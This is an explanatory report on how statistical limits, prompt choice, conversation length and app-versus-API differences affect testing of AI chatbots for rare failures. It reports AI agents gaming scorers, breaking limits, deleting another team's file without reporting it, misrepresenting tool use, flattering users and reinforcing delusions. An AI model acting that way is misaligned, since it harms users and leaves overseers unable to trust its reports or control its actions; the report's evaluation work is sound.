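As failures get rarer, testing by hand soon becomes impractical. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 35 of every 100,000 conversations. A tester would need about 8,560 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At one reply a minute, reading them would take 143 hours, or nearly 18 working days.

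Whether such a rate matters depends on how many people use the product and what the failure does to them. A class of 30 pupils who each ask five questions a week, for 36 school weeks, asks 5,400 questions a year. At 35 failures in 100,000, the class would meet about two a year. That is nothing to worry about if the product only gives away finished algebra solutions, but two replies that encourage a pupil to stop eating would be a reason to keep it out of school. No test that a teacher could carry out would be likely to reveal those replies.

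### When ten runs are enough

Some differences are large enough for a small test to detect. The security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by fooling the scoring system or breaking a limit. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

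In the results published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If a tester gave each model ten independent tasks, Astra would most likely not cheat at all, and Flash would probably cheat about six times. The chance that Flash would not cheat more often than Astra is less than one in a thousand. A lay tester could therefore tell these two models apart, provided that the tasks are similar to Gray Swan's.

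Telling similar rates apart takes far more runs. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a cheating rate of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Gemini's rate is nearly double, but in ten runs of each model, a Claude model would most likely not cheat at all, and Gemini 4 Neon would probably cheat once or not at all.

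To find the number of runs required, a tester has to choose two error rates. The first is the risk of announcing a difference that does not exist, usually set at 5%. The second is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist, known as the power of the test and usually set at 80%. With those choices, each product needs approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

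For 4.1% and 8.0%, this comes to roughly 585 runs per product. Because the formula divides by the squared difference, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs. Giving both products the same tasks can reduce the total somewhat, because the tester can then compare them task by task.

Even hundreds of runs may not be enough to rank models. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 11.4% for GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had the same true rate, chance would still put them at least 2.7 percentage points apart about one time in five, so the three OpenAI models are better described as cheating about equally often. Claude 4.7 Opus had a rate of 9.1%, and the gap between it and GPT-5.4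 is harder to attribute to chance.

Bias is difficult to detect because it may not be visible in any single reply. For example, a tool that drafts behaviour plans for pupils might recommend punishment in 30% of plans for pupils with one set of names, but in 45% for pupils with another set whose described behaviour is identical. Each plan would look reasonable, since many plans in both groups recommend punishment and many don't. The bias would show only when the two groups were compared. By the same formula, detecting it reliably would take about 160 plans for each set of names, so a teacher who used the tool for a single class would have no way of noticing it.

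### Repeating a question or rewording it

All these calculations assume independent runs, which is reasonable if the tester wants to know how a product responds to one particular question, because each repeat is a new draw. But repeats of one question are not independent evidence about homework questions in general. If the assistant gives away the answer to "solve 3x + 5 = 20" ten times out of ten, the teacher has learned a lot about how it handles that equation but little about how it handles the rest of the worksheet.

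Statisticians correct for this with a quantity called the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of runs of each question, and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same question. If *r* is 0, the result of one run doesn't help predict the next, and if *r* is 1, every run of a question gives the same result. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent runs.

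Suppose the teacher asks ten questions ten times each, for a total of 100 runs. Kelly and colleagues' results for Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's strongest models, imply an *r* of about 0.8. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, so the 100 runs give only about as much information as 12 independent runs. If all 100 were clean, the highest plausible failure rate across homework questions would be over 20%, not 3%. The correlation will differ for another product or another kind of failure, but repeats alone can't make ten questions represent a whole course. Similarly, the 72 replies that CCDH and CNN collected from each chatbot are, in the worst case, equivalent to only 18 independent replies, one for each scenario.

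Rewording a question adds more information than repeating it. Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 to 0.20 between versions of the same question for the 12 best models. If the teacher instead wrote ten versions of each question and asked each version once, an *r* of 0.2 would mean the 100 runs gave about as much information as 36 unrelated questions. A hundred unrelated questions would be better still, though few teachers have time to write them.

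The correlation is low because a small change in wording or layout can determine whether a model answers correctly. Among those 12 models, in most families where a model failed at all, it failed on only one version and answered the other three correctly in all six runs. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, which led to 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three versions combined. A tester who wrote only one of the easier versions could have repeated it many times and seen almost no errors.

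Rewording matters for harmful requests too. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that even innocent changes of wording could alter the probability of a harmful reply by several powers of ten. A tester limited to 30 runs will usually learn more from wording a question 30 ways than from repeating one wording 30 times. Repeats are useful afterwards, to check whether a failure was a fluke.

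### Estimating failures too rare to see

Angell and colleagues also gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, repeating each one far more often than any lay tester could. In one run at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 runs of each request at temperature 1.0, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Olmo-3-7B rose from 0.3% to 18%. Qwen2.5-7B tied with Llama on the single run but reached only 64% with repetition, a difference that the single run did not reveal.

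Part of the rise may be due to grading errors. An automatic judge that wrongly labels one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful would mistakenly flag 63% of requests if it graded 10,000 replies to each. Even so, many requests that a model almost always refuses still have a small chance of being answered.

Asking every question 10,000 times is expensive even for researchers, so several groups have tried to estimate rare failures from fewer runs. Because a question can be risky even if the one reply on record was harmless, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate for each test question the probability *p* that the model will produce the unwanted output. Most of these probabilities are tiny, and a few risky questions account for much of the danger.

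The researchers then convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores rise almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. Extending the line from a test of 900 questions gives a forecast for the riskiest question among 90,000. In tests involving dangerous chemicals and biological agents, 86% of forecasts over that range came within a factor of ten of the true value.

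A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may be enough for a company deciding whether a model needs more work before release. The method requires either the probabilities the model gave to particular words, which an app doesn't display, or a great many repeats of every question. It also assumes that the test questions come from the same source as the questions users will ask.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which needs deeper access to the model. They alter the model's internal activity to create a version that gives harmful answers much more often, and collect replies from that version. Each harmful reply gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so a reply that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model counts as one-thousandth of a failure. Harmless replies count as zero. The average weight over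 all the replies estimates how often the original model would fail.

This method can estimate a failure rate of around one in 10,000 from about 500 replies. Someone who only repeated the question would need about 30,000 runs, by the rule of three, for a good chance of seeing such a failure once. But the method requires altering the inside of the model, which nobody can do through its website, so only the company itself and researchers working on models with downloadable weights can use it.

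A third method, described in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), needs only prompts and replies. A program generates random prompts, scores the severity of each reply, and keeps the prompts that led to the worst ones. It then creates variations on those prompts and repeats the selection until the replies reach the severity the researchers want to study. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages lead to behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. The program can produce an estimate from as few as 200 replies.

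So far the researchers have tried this method only on replies that are far too long or repeat themselves, which a computer can score by counting. Harmful advice would be harder to score on a sliding scale. The prompts come from a mathematical rule applied to another model's vocabulary, not from anything people have typed, and the researchers warn that their probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The method needs only ordinary access to the model, but it requires programming skills.

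A lay tester can still concentrate on the riskiest questions. Larsen examined cases where a model had fully complied with a harmful request at least once in 20 runs. In half of them, a person repeating the request could expect to succeed within about two tries. If one of the teacher's ten questions draws a reply that stops just short of the solution, asking it ten more times is probably the quickest way to find out whether the assistant can give away the whole answer. Those extra runs don't belong in a failure rate, because the teacher chose to repeat a question that seemed likely to produce a failure.

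## Do testers' questions and conversations resemble ordinary use?

Repeatedly asking a risky question can show whether a homework assistant will ever give away the answer, but pupils mostly type other things. The failure rate a class experiences is the average of the assistant's failure rates on each kind of question, weighted by the share of chats in which pupils ask it.

Suppose the assistant hands over the solution in half of all attempts to get round the tutoring, but in only 1% of plain homework questions. Two of the teacher's ten questions were such attempts, so the teacher should expect a failure rate of about 11%. With the same assistant, a class that made such attempts in half of its chats would see a rate of about 25%, and a class that made them in one chat out of 50 would see about 2%.

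The teacher can only guess how often pupils will try it, but a company that runs a chatbot can check its stored conversations to see what people ask. OpenAI has used its records to measure how well hard questions predict behaviour in ordinary use.

### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then grades the new replies for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. The share of replies that show a behaviour becomes the forecast of how often the product will show it. After the release, the researchers grade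 real replies in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations with four successive versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. Software first removed account details and other identifying information. The researchers used only chats from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, temporary chats, API traffic and conversations with attached files. The sample is therefore broad but misses some ordinary use, such as a pupil attaching a worksheet and asking for help with it.

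The researchers compared the replayed conversations with a test set called Challenging Prompts. These prompts are also messages from real users, but OpenAI selected them because earlier models had replied badly. They used both methods to forecast the rates of nine kinds of forbidden content at each of three launches, giving 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate then changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts from the replayed conversations got the direction of the change right in 12 of those 13 cases, and forecasts from the challenging prompts did so in 7.

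The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, because three of the six misses were ties. No model failed any of the challenging prompts about extremism, so those prompts predicted no change at any launch. Without these three cases, the score is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10 for the challenging prompts. But because every model got a perfect score on the extremism prompts, they missed a rise in extremist replies in real use, from about 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

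The other three misses are more worrying for anyone who compares two versions of a product. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but in ordinary use it fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. A campaign group using the same prompts would have reported that the new version was more dangerous, which was true on those prompts but not in ordinary use.

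The challenging prompts are no better as a guide to which failures are common. These are some of Williams and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.4:

| Kind of content | Failure rate on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 real replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0% | 11.4 |

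On the challenging prompts, GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often on violence as on sexual content. In ordinary use, failures involving sexual content were eight times as common as those involving violence. No single conversion factor could estimate ordinary failure rates from the challenging prompts, because the rate on those prompts was about 60 times the ordinary rate for sexual content and over 1,200 times for violence.

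### Where the forecasts went wrong

Forecasts made by replaying real conversations can also be badly wrong. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, down from 11.0 for the previous version, but the real rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

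The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation's software and ChatGPT's. They calculate that without those differences, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. So even a tester who asks the right questions of the right model can get a badly wrong answer if the surrounding software differs.

Overall, the method also did no better than simply forecasting that GPT-5.4 would show each behaviour at the same rate as the model before it. The replayed conversations came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was no better. They were closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That is useful to a company worried about sudden changes, although nobody knows before a launch which categories will change that much.

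The researchers registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release, and revised them on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two mistakes in the analysis. Their estimates of actual rates were more accurate than those from the challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories, but they warn against treating that result as confirmed because of the late corrections.

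OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all its forecasts, and says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The conversations are private, so outsiders can't check these figures, and OpenAI's own model did the grading. But the company has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of challenging prompts, because it uses such prompts in its own launch decisions.

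### A defence of provocative questions

Most short tests that make the news, including those by CCDH and Reuters, use provocative questions much like the challenging prompts. If OpenAI's results carry over to other products, the percentages from such tests are a poor guide to how often a product misbehaves in ordinary use. They may also mislead readers about which problems are most common and whether a new version is better.

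Defenders can reply that such questions are meant to show what happens in the worst cases, not to measure how often they occur. Those cases may be rare and still matter more than anything else the product does. For example, a parent who wants to know what a chatbot says to a suicidal child isn't helped by learning that most children ask it about homework. Williams and colleagues also consider hard prompts essential for testing rare situations, because a disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million.

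Provocative questions are also the only kind likely to reveal much in a small lay test. The most common of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4 was making up facts, which the grader found in 322 of every 100,000 real replies. A group that asked 100 ordinary questions would have about a 28% chance of seeing it at least once. The group could ask ordinary questions for weeks without seeing most of the other behaviours.

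This defence works well for existence claims. It is weaker for a statement such as "53% of replies were harmful", even when the tester adds that the figure applies only to dangerous questions. An adult researcher's prompts may be blunter or more cunning than anything a distressed teenager would type. Estimating a failure rate for children in crisis requires a representative sample of what they write. Testers still need that sample if they limit the claim to dangerous questions, although the limit makes it easier to define.

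### Borrowing strangers' conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its creators gathered them between April 2023 and May 2024 by giving people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their chats published. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with newer OpenAI models and compared the results with the rates in real ChatGPT traffic.

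The estimates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of about three on average. If a behaviour occurred in 30 of every 100,000 replies, an error of that size would mean an estimate of 10 or 90. Some errors were much larger, with 95% of the estimates falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This is still impressive for conversations that were two or three years old. It is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to choose between similar products. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two GPT-5 models would do better in a category, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

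WildChat was least accurate for behaviours connected with agent-like work, in which the model uses tools or carries out a task in several steps. These include claiming to have finished a job that it hasn't and lying about which tools it used. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in six such categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest. That is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6-fold they report for eight categories that include all six, so the finding that these errors were larger is more reliable than the 37-fold figure.

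This is probably because the collection holds few conversations of this kind. About two-thirds of the sampled chats had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. A parent can learn something from old public chats about a chatbot that answers questions, but much less about an assistant that sends emails and books tickets.

One of Sheahan and Carroll's results suggests that provocative tests can still rank models much as ordinary chats do. They gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for anything wrong with the replies. Eleven of those models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates risky scenarios and runs them with a model. The WildChat results and the Petri scores put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

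Large overall differences between models are probably less affected by a change of questions than small, specific ones, which would explain why the agreement here is closer than the challenging prompts' 7 out of 13. Those prompts had to detect changes in one kind of content between neighbouring versions from one company, whereas the 11 models came from several companies and the scores covered all kinds of faults together. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday weaknesses, such as giving in to the user too readily or making things up. In that case, a model's rank would be a poor guide to how it behaves in the dangerous situations that Petri was built to explore.

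A lay group could draw 100 opening messages from WildChat and type them into an app, but it couldn't recreate the assistant's earlier replies in a longer chat. A teacher could use questions the class asked last term, which would be closer to that class's ordinary use.

### After the first reply

Both replay studies grade one reply per conversation. That reply can come late in a long chat, because the original chat can be cut off after any of the user's messages. In early experiments, OpenAI found no real benefit from simulating several further turns. The length of the test conversation may not matter much for average rates across millions of chats, but it seems to matter much more in the conversations that parents worry about.

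For Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), researchers from the organisation and psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm laboratory tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Claude on 13 mental health conditions common in teenagers. They used teen accounts for all but Claude, which has none because its terms require users to be over 18. They tried both single messages that stated a problem outright and long conversations in which symptoms emerged gradually. All four generally handled the single messages about suicide and self-harm well, but their replies became much worse in the long conversations.

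Two ChatGPT excerpts show how responses to a single message can differ from those in a longer conversation. When a tester wrote in a single message that they had been cutting themselves, ChatGPT offered two crisis lines and urged them to tell an adult they trusted. In a longer conversation, another tester mentioned "scratching" as a way of coping and then asked how to hide small scars from the swimming team. ChatGPT recommended pharmacy products, so a parent who tested it with only the first message would have been falsely reassured.

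Claude was a partial exception. In one conversation, a tester mentioned an impulsive tattoo, trouble concentrating and a sudden wish to leave school. Claude connected these, expressed more concern with each message and kept urging the tester to talk to someone. It did less well with signs of an eating disorder, which it treated for a long time as a digestive problem.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the short messages were blunt and the long conversations were indirect. Some of the deterioration may have occurred because the hints were harder to recognise. Responses could also deteriorate quickly. Meta AI suggested that a tester who sometimes vomited after meals might have an eating disorder, but dropped the subject one message later, when the tester blamed an upset stomach. To separate the effects of length and indirectness, a tester could put the same blunt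 sentence at the start of one chat and at the end of a long one.

The strongest evidence that conversation length itself matters comes from OpenAI. The company wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, it said ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intentions, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI can see real conversations and had no obvious reason to invent a weakness in its main product. It did not say how many messages this takes or how often it happens.

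OpenAI has since reported progress. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company found an updated GPT-5 to be over 95% reliable in longer and more challenging conversations. heise online's *ChatGPT* explains that "reliable" means responding as OpenAI's own specification prescribes, a standard that a psychiatrist might not share. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, after further changes, safe responses in the company's tests of long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It does not give the rates before and after, so readers can't work out how many unsafe responses remain.

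The same update lets ChatGPT keep short notes about serious warning signs for a limited time and use them in later chats. A conversation on Monday may therefore affect a reply on Thursday, and a parent who opens a single new chat won't see this effect.

### Twenty messages with a simulated believer

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 56 conversations, each with 20 user messages and 20 replies. Half took place on the ChatGPT website and half through the API. The opening messages included conspiracy theories about vaccines and signs of early mania. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user willing to be led into delusional thinking. For the website conversations, research assistants manually copied each message between the two models. Two assistants graded every reply for four good behaviours, such as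 suggesting outside help, and four bad ones, such as treating a delusion as true.

On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall, but at different points in the conversation. GPT-4o did so most often around the fourth turn and less and less afterwards. GPT-5 did so infrequently at first and more often as the conversation went on, with a peak near the end. Someone who stopped after five messages would have concluded that GPT-4o was more careful.

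GPT-4o and GPT-5 were similar in how much they reinforced delusions and escalated emotions over the first few turns, but GPT-4o was much worse on both in the second half. One assistant noted that GPT-4o calmed the user down and recommended professional help for the first five turns, but began to escalate rapidly after about the seventh. Another noted the opposite in a conversation with GPT-5 about a conspiracy theory, where the early replies mostly fed the delusion and the later ones steered the user towards help. A short test could therefore have made GPT-4o seem safer, and GPT-5 more harmful, than they were over a full conversation.

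The two graders agreed only moderately. The correlation between their scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.41 for individual behaviours and 0.52 for the good and bad totals. It varied widely between behaviours, with 0.68 for suggesting outside help, which is fairly easy to spot, and only 0.09 for harmful advice. The finding about when each model suggested help is therefore more reliable than any of the study's results on harmful advice.

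There were only 14 conversations per model on the website, and the researchers note that many real users go well beyond 20 turns. They also had not checked their simulated user against real conversations. The study is good evidence that behaviour can change within a chat, but a different user might have reached the same point much sooner than the seventh turn, or never.

### Users who leave things out

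An experiment on medical advice suggests that simulated users can be a poor substitute for people. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine being ill. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted health website.

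When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those using one. The models alone made the right decision about what to do 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as people without a chatbot.

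In the transcripts, users often didn't tell the model enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in only seven of those did the user add symptoms later. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, instead of 95%. Many users then failed to recognise the correct suggestion. The models offered an average of about two conditions per conversation, and only a third of these were right.

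Small differences in wording also had serious consequences. Two participants sent the model very similar descriptions of the brain haemorrhage symptoms. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

A reporter who checks a chatbot's medical advice usually starts with a clear case and knows the right answer. They include the symptoms that matter and can tell good suggestions from bad ones, so the test comes closer to measuring the 95% than the 34%. The same applies when Which? has experts score answers about tax and consumer rights. The scores describe the quality of the replies, which may be much higher than the quality of the decisions savers would make after reading them.

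Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. Their scores for naming conditions in each scenario were unrelated to the real participants' scores, so they didn't show which scenarios people would find hard. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten made the right decision about what to do or all ten made the wrong one. Kirgis and colleagues' simulated believer may have been similarly uniform, which is another reason not to read much into the exact turn at which ChatGPT changed course.

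The experiment took place between August and October 2024, and companies have since replaced all three models with stronger ones. A chatbot that asked better questions about symptoms could recover some of the lost information. The participants were also healthy people reading a scenario, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or less coherently. The gap may well have changed in size, but a tester who supplies all the relevant facts still can't detect it.

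### From a few good answers to a wrong expectation

After a check, the tester has to decide what else to trust the product with. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied this kind of inference in an online survey. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then change the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, on subjects from law to arithmetic.

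For most pairs of questions picked at random, people did not change their estimates, presumably because they saw no connection between, say, a question about a television comedy and an arithmetic problem. They were more likely to change their estimates after a wrong answer (a 46% chance) than after a right one (32%), according to a statistical model based on the survey. One embarrassing screenshot may therefore affect a product's reputation more than one good reply, even if both are equally weak evidence.

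A correct answer to one question can mislead people about others that look related. People who saw a model solve a puzzle about footballers swapping positions became more confident that it would solve an almost identical one. Llama 2 got the first right and the second wrong. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. These are old models, but the much newer ones in *Humanity's First Exam* had a similar weakness.

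Vafa and colleagues express the consequence in a formula. A standard test scores a model *f* on a fixed set of questions. In real life, people choose which questions to give it, so its success rate is

Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

Here *t* is 1 if the model answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and *h* is the share of people's questions that are *x*. This share depends on the model, because people decide what to ask partly from what they have seen it do.

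A better model can therefore give worse results. In the researchers' example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do advanced calculus, but not elementary calculus. A user who understands the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and always gets correct answers. A user who sees the second model succeed at advanced calculus may trust it with all of mathematics, and will get wrong answers to elementary calculus problems.

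The researchers looked for this effect in eight models by comparing what each could do with what people would expect of it. GPT-4 matched expectations best for users willing to rely on a model they thought more likely right than wrong, but worst for users who demanded 99% confidence. The differences at the 99% level were very small, with GPT-4 scoring 0.379 and the best model 0.392. The researchers also estimated people's expectations with a statistical model instead of surveying them about every pair. The result gives reason to suspect that capable products lead people to trust them too much, but it doesn't establish how large the problem is.

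The formula also applies to the homework assistant. If the teacher sees the assistant handle seven equations well and tells the class to use it for all their mathematics, *h* changes. Pupils start asking about fractions, geometry and statistics, so a larger share of ordinary use consists of questions the check never covered.

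## Does the tester get the same product as everyone else?

The teacher tests the homework assistant in the same app that pupils will use, which most researchers don't do. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) points out that OpenAI has no API that directly returns what a ChatGPT user would see on the website. Researchers who test through the API have to assume that the product behaves much as the API does.

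### The same questions through the API and the app

Wang, Baumann and colleagues at Stanford University tested that assumption between March and May 2026. They compared seven systems (two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini) with the closest matching models in the API. Six of their nine question sets covered general knowledge and reasoning, and the other three covered social bias, difficult facts and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

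The researchers ran each question five times through each route. Software held the question until every session was ready, then sent it to all of them within seconds, so an update between the two tests is very unlikely to explain a difference. The researchers also switched off memory, chat history and, where they could, web search and other tools.

Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points lower in the apps than through the API (95% interval 1.2 to 5.6). The apps were also less consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time in the apps and 96.9% through the API.

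A gap of 3.4 points is about one extra wrong answer in 30 questions, which the teacher would not notice. But some individual gaps were much larger. On short puzzles about which person or thing a sentence refers to, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in ChatGPT.

The largest average gap was in sycophancy. The test uses 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post has a second version with the moral roles reversed, so a model that sides with the writer both times is probably just agreeing with whoever asks. The table shows how often each system did that:

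| System | Sided with both writers, API | Sided with both writers, app |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 32% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 15% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 13% | 21% |

GPT-5.3 Instant was the most sycophantic of the seven through the API. Its result barely changed in the app, but four of the others were worse than it there. A parent who used the API results to choose the chatbot least likely to flatter a teenager would have ranked Gemini 3 Flash Fast second, but it came fifth when tested in the app.

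The correlation between the API and app rankings averaged 0.52 across the nine question sets. It was 0.96 on the difficult facts, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on a general-knowledge test where every system scored between about 92% and 96%. Published API results can therefore help a reader tell a strong product from a weak one, but not choose between two good ones.

The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the apps, which outsiders can't yet do reliably. Adding publicly circulated versions of the apps' hidden instructions made the API about as inconsistent as the apps, but had almost no effect on accuracy. The average accuracy gap between them, ignoring its direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the temperature made no significant difference to accuracy, and changing how long a model could reason mattered in only one of eight tests.

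The study's main weakness is that the app and the API may have been running different versions of a model. If they were, some of the gap comes from the models rather than the layers around them, but a parent would still get the app's answers. The researchers also used standard test questions instead of ordinary conversations, and tested only one subscription per company. For ChatGPT, that was the Enterprise plan, which few families have.

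### Are the apps stricter?

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Dual Standards* that, as might be expected, companies put more safeguards in apps for the public than in tools for programmers. In October 2025 they put 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT, once through the API and once by hand on the website, and compared each pair of replies to see which was more guarded.

Their evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Two of the researchers judged the website's reply more guarded in six of Gemini's pairs and the API's in four. For ChatGPT, the figures were three and one. GPT-4o's ratings showed a larger difference for Gemini (18 against 9), but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. Claude Haiku rated ChatGPT's website more guarded in 78 pairs and the API in 5, but its ratings of those pairs matched the researchers' only 14% of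 the time. A separate classifier rated Gemini's API replies as more restricted than its website replies. Each statement was sent only once by each route, so some of the differences may also be ordinary variation between runs.

Other studies have found differences between the API and the app in both directions. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models validated pseudo-science. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the website, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 and 35.7. In Kirgis and colleagues' test with a simulated believer, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, but GPT-5 was slightly worse in ChatGPT. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave seven models psychological questionnaires and found that their answers were less hostile through the API. No simple rule converts API results into app results,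 so testers who want to know how the app behaves have to test it directly.

### Different plans, different models

People using the same app may not be using the same model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), subscribers to the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans got GPT-6 Sol starting in October, while people on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan got GPT-6 Luna. In late November, OpenAI gave the same four plans GPT-6.2. Schock (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* that OpenAI gave no date for releasing it to Free and Go users.

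This affects consistency as well as speed. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Luna was far less consistent than the best models. A reporter who tests ChatGPT on a newspaper's paid account to advise families who use the free version is testing a different model from the one those families use. The brand is an even poorer guide to behaviour than the product's name. For instance, Which? found that two of Google's AI tools answered differently.

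The model can also change during a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may switch to another model when a subscriber reaches the limit on its slower reasoning modes. A tester who types 200 difficult questions in an afternoon is much more likely to reach that limit than someone who asks three a day, so the last replies in a long check may come from a different model than the first.

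New features don't reach everyone at once either. When OpenAI introduced always-on agents in September 2026, it excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also said some eligible users might not see another feature right away. A reporter in London and a reader in Chicago can therefore have different tools on the same plan.

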